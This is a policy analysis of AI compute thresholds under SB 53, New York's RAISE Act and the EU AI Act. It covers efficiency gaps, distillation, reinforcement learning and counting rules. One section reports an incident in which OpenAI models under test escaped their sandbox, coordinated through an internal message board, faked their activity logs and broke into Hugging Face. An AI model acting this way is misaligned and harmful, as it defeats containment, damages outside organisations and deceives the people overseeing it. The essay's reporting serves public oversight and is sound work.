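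GPT-4.5 would make a cleaner comparison with DeepSeek-V3, since their scores are almost equal and their release dates are only a month apart. DeepSeek was about 30 times as efficient if OpenAI used 10^26 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, and about 9 times as efficient if it used 3 × 10^25. OpenAI has not published the figure, so only a regulator that received it could calculate the ratio.

For 2026, outsiders have even less information, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures did not include a compute total for any single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest training runs have "likely" exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

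How long companies keep their methods to themselves still gives a rough estimate of the efficiency gap between them. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, a developer whose methods are six months ahead is about 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals, and one that is a year ahead is 2.8 times as efficient. The same lead produces a larger gap when efficiency improves faster. With a doubling time of 2.7 to 3.2 months, as Cotra's estimate implies for Anthropic, a developer six months ahead is 3.7 to 4.8 times as efficient.

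The spread could therefore grow even if every company keeps its secrets for as long as before. Suppose two companies start out equally efficient, and one continues to double its efficiency every 8 months while the other speeds up to Cotra's range. After a year, the faster company is 5 to 8 times as efficient.

### The data that would settle the spread

Companies already have most of what a regulator would need, including the results of the small trials they run before a large training run. Davidson thinks they probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish it, including how their new methods perform with the previous year's compute. METR has seen Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. Measuring how far developers differ in algorithmic efficiency would require the same figures from several companies, in the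 same units.

A regulator could ask each developer to train small models with its current methods at a few fixed sizes, such as 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and test them all the same way. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the three runs would cost less than $0.8 million, about 1% of the cost of a 10^26 run. The tests could follow those of Patel and Han, who scored their models on ten benchmarks because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data. They chose fairly easy benchmarks because small models fail hard ones.

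Trials at a single size would not be enough. Suppose developer P's methods double its efficiency at every scale, while developer Q's methods bring no gain at 10^22 FLOP but a gain that grows with compute as C^0.2. At 10^22 FLOP, P looks twice as efficient as Q. At 10^25, Q's gain is fourfold, so Q is twice as efficient as P. Trials at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would show Q's gain rising from 1x to 1.6x to 2.5x, overtaking P's constant 2x. Officials would still have to extrapolate from 10^24 to the size of a real run, but over a much shorter distance than Gundlach and colleagues did.

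The ratchet effect would give developers a reason to do badly in these trials, and the easiest way would be to submit last year's methods. Officials could catch this by comparing the trial code with the code for the developer's latest large training run, which the European Commission can now request.

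## Data, distillation and later training as further hidden inputs

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, for generating training text, and for large models that they use to teach smaller ones. The figure a developer reports therefore depends on which of these activities the law requires it to count. Some of what makes a model capable uses hardly any compute.

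### The choice of training data

Training on each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but a model learns much more from some text than from other text. For example, it learns more from a clear explanation of a chemical reaction than from an advert copied across a thousand websites. Developers therefore remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code, mathematics and other material to include.

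In 2024, the DataComp-LM project tested how much the choice of training text matters. It gave researchers a fixed pool of 240 trillion tokens from the web and standard training recipes, so that they could vary the text selected and keep everything else the same. Filtering the pages with a model mattered most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of the selected tokens scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It beat the best earlier model with fully public data by 6.6 points and used 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 1.1 × 10^23 for the DataComp-LM model. The developers' methods also differed, so data may not explain the whole gap. Patel and Han also attribute most of the recent progress in pretraining to data.

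Compute rules capture little of the work done on data. The European Commission (2025) tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This would seem to include running a model to filter text, but that is a tiny part of the total. The Commission leaves out exploratory research, so providers do not have to count the experiments they ran to learn which text to keep. People also improve data by writing questions, correcting answers and buying archives, which uses no FLOP.

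Private data matters more as public text runs short. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text and says leading models used around 15 trillion. Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again.

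### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next, such as "antibiotics" after "The doctor prescribed a course of". In distillation, a smaller model, the student, can also learn the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. The teacher might give 60% to "antibiotics", 20% to "steroids" and 5% to "injections". The student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to learn from many. The teacher can also write new text for the student, called synthetic data, such as exercises with worked answers.

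DistilBERT, released in 2019, was an early demonstration of distillation. Its developers built a student with half as many layers as Google's language model BERT and trained it to match BERT's outputs. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train. An official who knew only the compute figure would have expected a much weaker model.

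Synthetic data can also take a lot of compute to produce. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, went further and used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

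For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model. It also does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly available data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. A provider could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though its rivals could then use it too.

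The line between distillation and reuse is also unclear. The Commission counts an older model's training compute if the new model starts from its parameters, but its rule on distillation leaves out the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT's developers started their student from some of BERT's layers, so the first rule would seem to include BERT's training compute while the second excludes it. Only the distillation rule would apply to a student that started from random numbers.

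In the text AGORA reproduces, California's counting clause does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording.

An earlier New York bill, on the State Senate website, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, without counting the teacher's compute. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The version signed in December 2025 applied this rule only to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The March 2026 amendment then removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

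The earlier bill's distillation clause covered only students of a model that had itself passed 10^26 operations, so a model distilled from one of those students would have escaped it. Developers would also have had to judge whether a student and its teacher had similar capabilities, which is the judgement a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

Sometimes the teacher belongs to another company. American developers have complained to the government about foreign rivals that train on the outputs of the American companies' models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that companies may be able to fairly easily stop rivals from collecting outputs directly, but will find it harder to stop them from buying conversations collected by third parties. A developer that trains on such conversations doesn't know how much compute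 was used to train the teacher, and has good reason not to mention the teacher.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. A pretrained model may have learned the mathematics it needs but rarely put the steps together in the right order. RL trains it to do so more reliably and to reason at greater length.

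DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, so its scores before and after RL can be compared clearly. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, it scored 10% at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 rounds of parameter updates. Epoch AI estimates that this RL used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. The scaling law used earlier implies that using the same compute for longer pretraining would have reduced loss by less than 1%. RL helps most with problems that have checkable answers, so its effect on a mathematics competition is probably close to its maximum.

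The pretrained model was DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding one-fifth for RL gives about 4 × 10^24, still well below the European threshold. An accurate report would have shown a 20% increase in compute for a model that had become seven times as likely to solve an AIME problem.

OpenAI's models show a similar jump. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. But o1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of extra compute at the time of use. Kaplan's examples of models with similar loss and different scores have the same limitation.

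In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. If RL started at a tenth of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about five months. That pace could not last once RL took up most of a company's training chips, but by then RL could make up half or more of the reported training compute.

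European and American rules count the compute used for RL. However, the European Commission lets providers leave out the training of reward models, which score answers that no simple program can check. Epoch AI notes that a developer may generate millions of responses to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers credited strong reward models with helping to win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer that puts extra compute into its reward model can therefore report less than one that puts the same amount into a longer RL run, even if the first developer ends up with the better model.

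### Compute spent when the model is used

A finished model can do more if it has more compute to work with. It can reason for longer, or attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

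If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, one attempt will usually fail, but at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. Extra attempts help most on tasks where success is easy to recognize, such as hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked.

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of spending. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute. The error rate fell by almost half, even though both tests used the same trained model and therefore the same training compute.

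Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model far better at programming by giving it access to external software and databases.

Compute thresholds do not account for these inputs. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Caputo argues that the Act would capture the real source of reasoning models' capability only if officials read "cumulative compute" very broadly. Soon after OpenAI released its first two o1 models in 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* judged that California's SB 1047 would probably not have covered either of them.

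The developer cannot count this compute in advance, because customers decide how much to use, but it can measure how scores rise with more compute. The earlier New York bill would have made use of such measurements by requiring developers to describe how their tests assessed whether a model could become more dangerous with "increased computational resources" or in combination with other software. The 2026 amendment's list of topics for a safety framework includes neither.

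### Three problems with compute-based policy

Epoch AI groups these difficulties into three issues. Different uses of compute add different amounts of capability, the usual totals leave out the compute for some methods, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

Broader counting rules can largely fix the omissions. The European Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could start counting the compute used to train teacher and reward models. The company-wide logs that Dean and Larsen propose would go further and include every teacher model and failed experiment.

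Officials could account for the unequal value of different kinds of compute by giving RL extra weight in the total. If each RL operation counted ten times, a model with 1 unit of pretraining and 0.2 units of RL would total 3 units, while one with 1.2 units of pretraining and no RL would total 1.2. But nobody knows the right weight. Epoch AI points out that the gain from RL may depend on how good the pretrained model and the reward model are, so a single weight would be wrong for many developers. Any fixed weight would also encourage developers to move work into whichever activity counted least.

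Counting compute can't solve the third problem. Epoch AI suggests adding capability tests and regulating particular applications or whole organisations. Like Heim and Koessler, it still thinks compute can help find the models that deserve scrutiny.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Under the law, it must favour definitions that are simple and that developers can apply before training begins. A fuller count of training inputs would be neither simple nor possible to apply before training, because a developer may not know in advance how much RL or synthetic data it will need.

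### One student under four counts

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then generates 4 trillion tokens of exercises. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company keeps half of the exercises and combines them with 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text to train a student model with 50 billion parameters. The student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

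| What the rule counts | Reported compute for the student |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10^24 |
| Also all the text the teacher generated, as in the EU | 7 × 10^24 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.57 × 10^26 |

The student is below the European threshold on the first two counts and above it on the others. Only the last count puts it above the American threshold. The company could honestly report any of these figures, depending on the counting rule.

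Including all of the teacher's training creates its own errors. If the same teacher also taught a model with 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, that model's total would also be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, although it would be much weaker. Dividing the teacher's training among its students seems fairer, but each student's total then depends on how many others there are. The third count would be right if there were ten students. If the company trained 100, each one's share would fall to 1.5 × 10^24, and the student in the example would drop to 8.5 × 10^24, below the European threshold, with no change in its capability.

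Suppose tests show that the student is as capable as a model trained by the reference method with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's own training compute understates that figure tenfold, and the full count overstates it about fivefold. A regulator could learn this only by testing the student.

### What a complete count would still miss

A detailed, audited count would stop developers from hiding compute in teachers, reward models and synthetic data, but officials still wouldn't know whether the data was any good. Two developers could report the same amounts of compute for pretraining, RL and synthetic data even if one had chosen its text as carefully as the DataComp-LM researchers did and the other had used whatever it could find.

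Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading models differ in capability when their full compute counts are similar. A regulator could estimate this by collecting itemised compute counts for a few dozen recent models and testing each model with several amounts of compute per question. If models with similar counts got similar scores, better counting would be enough for most purposes. If their scores still differed widely, the remaining difference would come mainly from data and methods.

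An auditor with access to two companies could separate those two causes by training four small models with the same compute, one for each combination of a company's method and a company's data. Suppose the first company's method and data together give an effective compute of 4 units, each mixed pair gives 2, and the second company's method and data give 1. Better data and better methods would then each account for a twofold advantage. The auditor would have to run all four trials itself, because neither company would want its rival to see its data.

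## What a 10^26 line caught and missed in 2026

California's lawmakers chose 10^26 operations to pick out the few most powerful models. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed in September 2025. She added that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with it (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She must have meant the compute threshold, since Google's revenue is far above the law's $500 million test. She had no official count to rely on because California does not collect compute figures.

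### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP. This is the best public evidence of what the line misses. He said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute the company needs. According to IT之家, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed up that work even if training runs hardly grow. He acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the question had become too important to keep secret.

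That majority includes small, cheap models, which nobody expected to need 10^26 FLOP. The more important part of the statement is about the models that advanced the state of the art, which McCandlish did not name.

The figure includes RL and other later training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on X. It is less clear whether the figure includes the training of teacher models. Vladimir Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Claude Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could be under the line while its teacher was over it.

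Nesov thinks some larger models may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5. But he thinks the statement puts some other Opus models below the line, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

His own estimates show how far off an outsider can be. Before the disclosure, he put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure follows from 650 billion parameters in use for each token and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens:

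6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, he guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of assumptions had seemed plausible to a careful observer, and they put the same models on opposite sides of the line.

Nesov also had to guess how many bits Anthropic uses to store numbers during training. An older chip such as the H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. An outsider who knew exactly which chips a company used, and for how long, could still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two. SB 53 doesn't specify a precision, so it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same.

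### A tenfold disagreement about the leading models

Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, put the compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements can be true, since Sacks was describing leading models and McCandlish most of Anthropic's. OpenAI or Google may use ten times as much compute as Anthropic. But any Claude model that advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. Nesov guesses that even Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

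Some readers worried more about international agreements than about California. backslashN was thinking of Plan A, a proposal in which developers could safely publish better training methods because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a leading model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner than expected under the plan. Another commenter concluded that a secret project would be easier to run, so any pause in development would have to be shorter.

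Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered since have tripled effective compute, a developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. On his numbers, a developer could match Fable 5 while staying just within the American line.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

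In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had isolated them from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

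The AI agents had also left notes for one another on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. According to an account of METR's investigation by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests.

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. He replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed the possible thresholds: the compute figure, the company's finances, death or injury to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI easily passes the revenue test, which leaves the compute figure and the amount of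 harm.

McCandlish blames the compute line. KQED says the law requires reports only on incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's explanation is sufficient on its own. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI told the hearing that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Without an injury or a billion-dollar loss, the intrusion would not have required a report even under a lower compute line.

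The compute line could still have mattered for the one category of incident in the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, that does not require an injury. This category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that the category applied, but only if at least one of the models involved had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI has not published that figure for either model it named.

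Either way, the state learned about the intrusion because the companies chose to disclose it, as Snow acknowledged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

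OpenAI's request would not change the definition of a frontier model, however, so the amended law would still not have applied to its models if they had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's proposal for a lower line would cover more models but would not widen the list of incidents. California would need both changes to be sure of receiving a report on the next such attack.

### What the state's review recommends

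Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI laws on 18 September. He asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Four outside experts advised the state, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

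The state published the result two months later. The review recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more types of incidents and be able to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

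The governor's recommendations include no compute figure. They propose standards for "all AI companies", which would keep models from being missed but would also cover every startup. Testing a two-person company's small model at every stage would be expensive, and the state would learn little from it, so any bill based on the review would probably need a way to choose which models to test.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that a law focused on the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, he thought Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

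Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to work with the legislature to implement the recommendations once he takes office (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that a bill would need a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner.

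### The argument over 10^25

McCandlish says that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. The company now wants a line of 10^25 for models from large developers. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said the company had searched 141,000 of its own test records after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One of the models was not a frontier model, and Guru asked whether lawmakers should lower the line now that weaker models were also doing dangerous things.

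Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most developers because, if its training is as efficient as it believes, more of its strong models than its rivals' would fall between the two lines.

Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and tests its models, so a rule that covers more of them may not be much more of a burden. Adding a model to an existing system costs less than building the system. A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule is expensive for the company, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how expensive this one would be.

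Sacks says that a line 100 times below the leading models would put most of the cost on smaller companies and independent developers whose models are far less capable. Large companies, he argues, could absorb the cost more easily and would gain an advantage over them.

The bunching formula gives some support to this argument. Suppose the duties cost $2.8 million, which is 4% of the cost of a 10^26 run at Heim and Koessler's price. With the line at 10^26, developers that would otherwise use up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP stop at the line. With the line at 10^25, the same duties cost 40% as much as a run at the line, and developers stop there if they would otherwise use up to

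(√0.1 + √0.04)² ≈ 0.27 units, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer at the top of that range would cut its compute by more than 60% and end up with a noticeably weaker model. If the duties cost only $70,000, the range would end at 1.2 × 10^25. The strength of Sacks's objection therefore depends on what small developers would have to do.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a simpler argument for the present line, which is that the compute and revenue figures give the law a clear and limited scope. It concedes that the definition of a frontier model could be better. The legislature also included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

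Lowering the line to 10^25 just once would not work for long. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a developer in January 2028 will need a third as much compute as today for the same result. At the rate Cotra's estimate implies for Anthropic, a developer will need perhaps 17 to 28 times less. A tenfold cut that took effect then might already be out of date for the most efficient developer.

### Counting both kinds of error

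Published figures give only a rough count of the capable models each line misses and the weak ones it covers. The forecasts below are Kumar and Manning's medians, and the yearly figures are the differences between their 2025 and 2026 totals.

| | Line at 10^26 | Line at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| New models above the line in 2026 (forecast) | 17 | 32 |
| All models above the line by the end of 2026 (forecast) | 24 | 77 |
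| Capable models known to be below the line | Some state-of-the-art Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Weak models known to be above the line | No clear example | Llama 3.1 405B |

The last two rows come from the few developers that have published enough about their training compute. A line at 10^25 would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and missed DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of the two. Weak models above 10^26 are harder to find because companies that train at that scale mostly keep their compute totals secret.

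Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would add 53 models to the total at the end of 2026. Developers released about 38 of those before 2026, and newer models have overtaken most of them. A law that applied only to new releases would cover about 15 more models a year, a much smaller burden than all 53.

How many of those 15 would be weak depends on how much compute the leading models used, and estimates differ. If the leaders used 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, a model just above 10^25 would need to be 100 times as efficient to match them, far more than any known difference between developers. Most of the newly covered models would then be well behind. If some of the leading models took about 7 × 10^25, as Nesov now guesses for the Opus 4 models, a model just above 10^25 would need to be only seven times as efficient. The estimated efficiency gap between Meta and DeepSeek, after allowing for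 time, was a factor of 3 to 12, so several of the 15 might then be among the best models in the world.

Anthropic's disclosure also makes the forecast less reliable. If other companies have been training strong models with less compute than outsiders assumed, fewer than 17 new models crossed 10^26 in 2026, and more models fall between the two lines.

A model far behind the leaders may still deserve attention. Guru described attackers who split an operation into simple steps, hand the easy ones to weaker models that anyone can download, and return to a leading model to finish the attack. A regulator worried about such attacks would not count every weak model above the line as an error, though it would learn little from testing them all.

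### What a revenue test adds

The cost objection is much weaker if the lower line applies only to large companies, as Anthropic proposes. Suppose a law set the line at 10^25 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and kept it at 10^26 for everyone else. A startup that trained a weak model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no new duties, but a large company that trained a strong model with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be exempt. Sacks was responding to a call for federal legislation, which could include a size test or leave it out.

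The number of companies matters more than the number of models because a company writes its safety framework once. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers. Several of the 12 are among the richest companies in the world, so the test would exempt few of the developers that made most of the models.

A revenue test would still miss a laboratory with plenty of investors' money but few customers. If it trained a very strong model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its low revenue would exempt it from the lower line, and its efficient training would keep it below the higher one. A test based on spending or money raised would cover it, but would lead to more disputes over what to count.

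### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

The European Commission should already have many of the missing numbers from the notices that providers must send it. Without naming companies, it could publish how many reported models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, how many are above 10^26, and how many developers made them. Californian lawmakers could then use an actual count instead of a forecast.

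They would also need to know how strong the models between the two lines are. Anyone could compare these models with those above 10^26 if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published the training compute and test scores of their 2026 models, counted in the same way and with any teacher models listed separately. If the models between the lines scored nearly as high, the case for a lower line would be strong. If they scored like the leading models of a year or two earlier, Sacks would be mostly right about what the lower line would cover.

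His objection about cost could also be tested with evidence from Europe, which has applied its heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP since August 2025. Smaller companies that crossed that line could publish what compliance cost them. For the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Emergency Services could say which of SB 53's conditions the incident failed to meet, and OpenAI could say how much compute it used to train the models involved.

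California's Department of Technology must make its recommendation on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Unless companies or the Commission publish more before then, the department will have to weigh McCandlish's "most" against Sacks's 10^27 without a public training compute total for any of the leading models of 2026.
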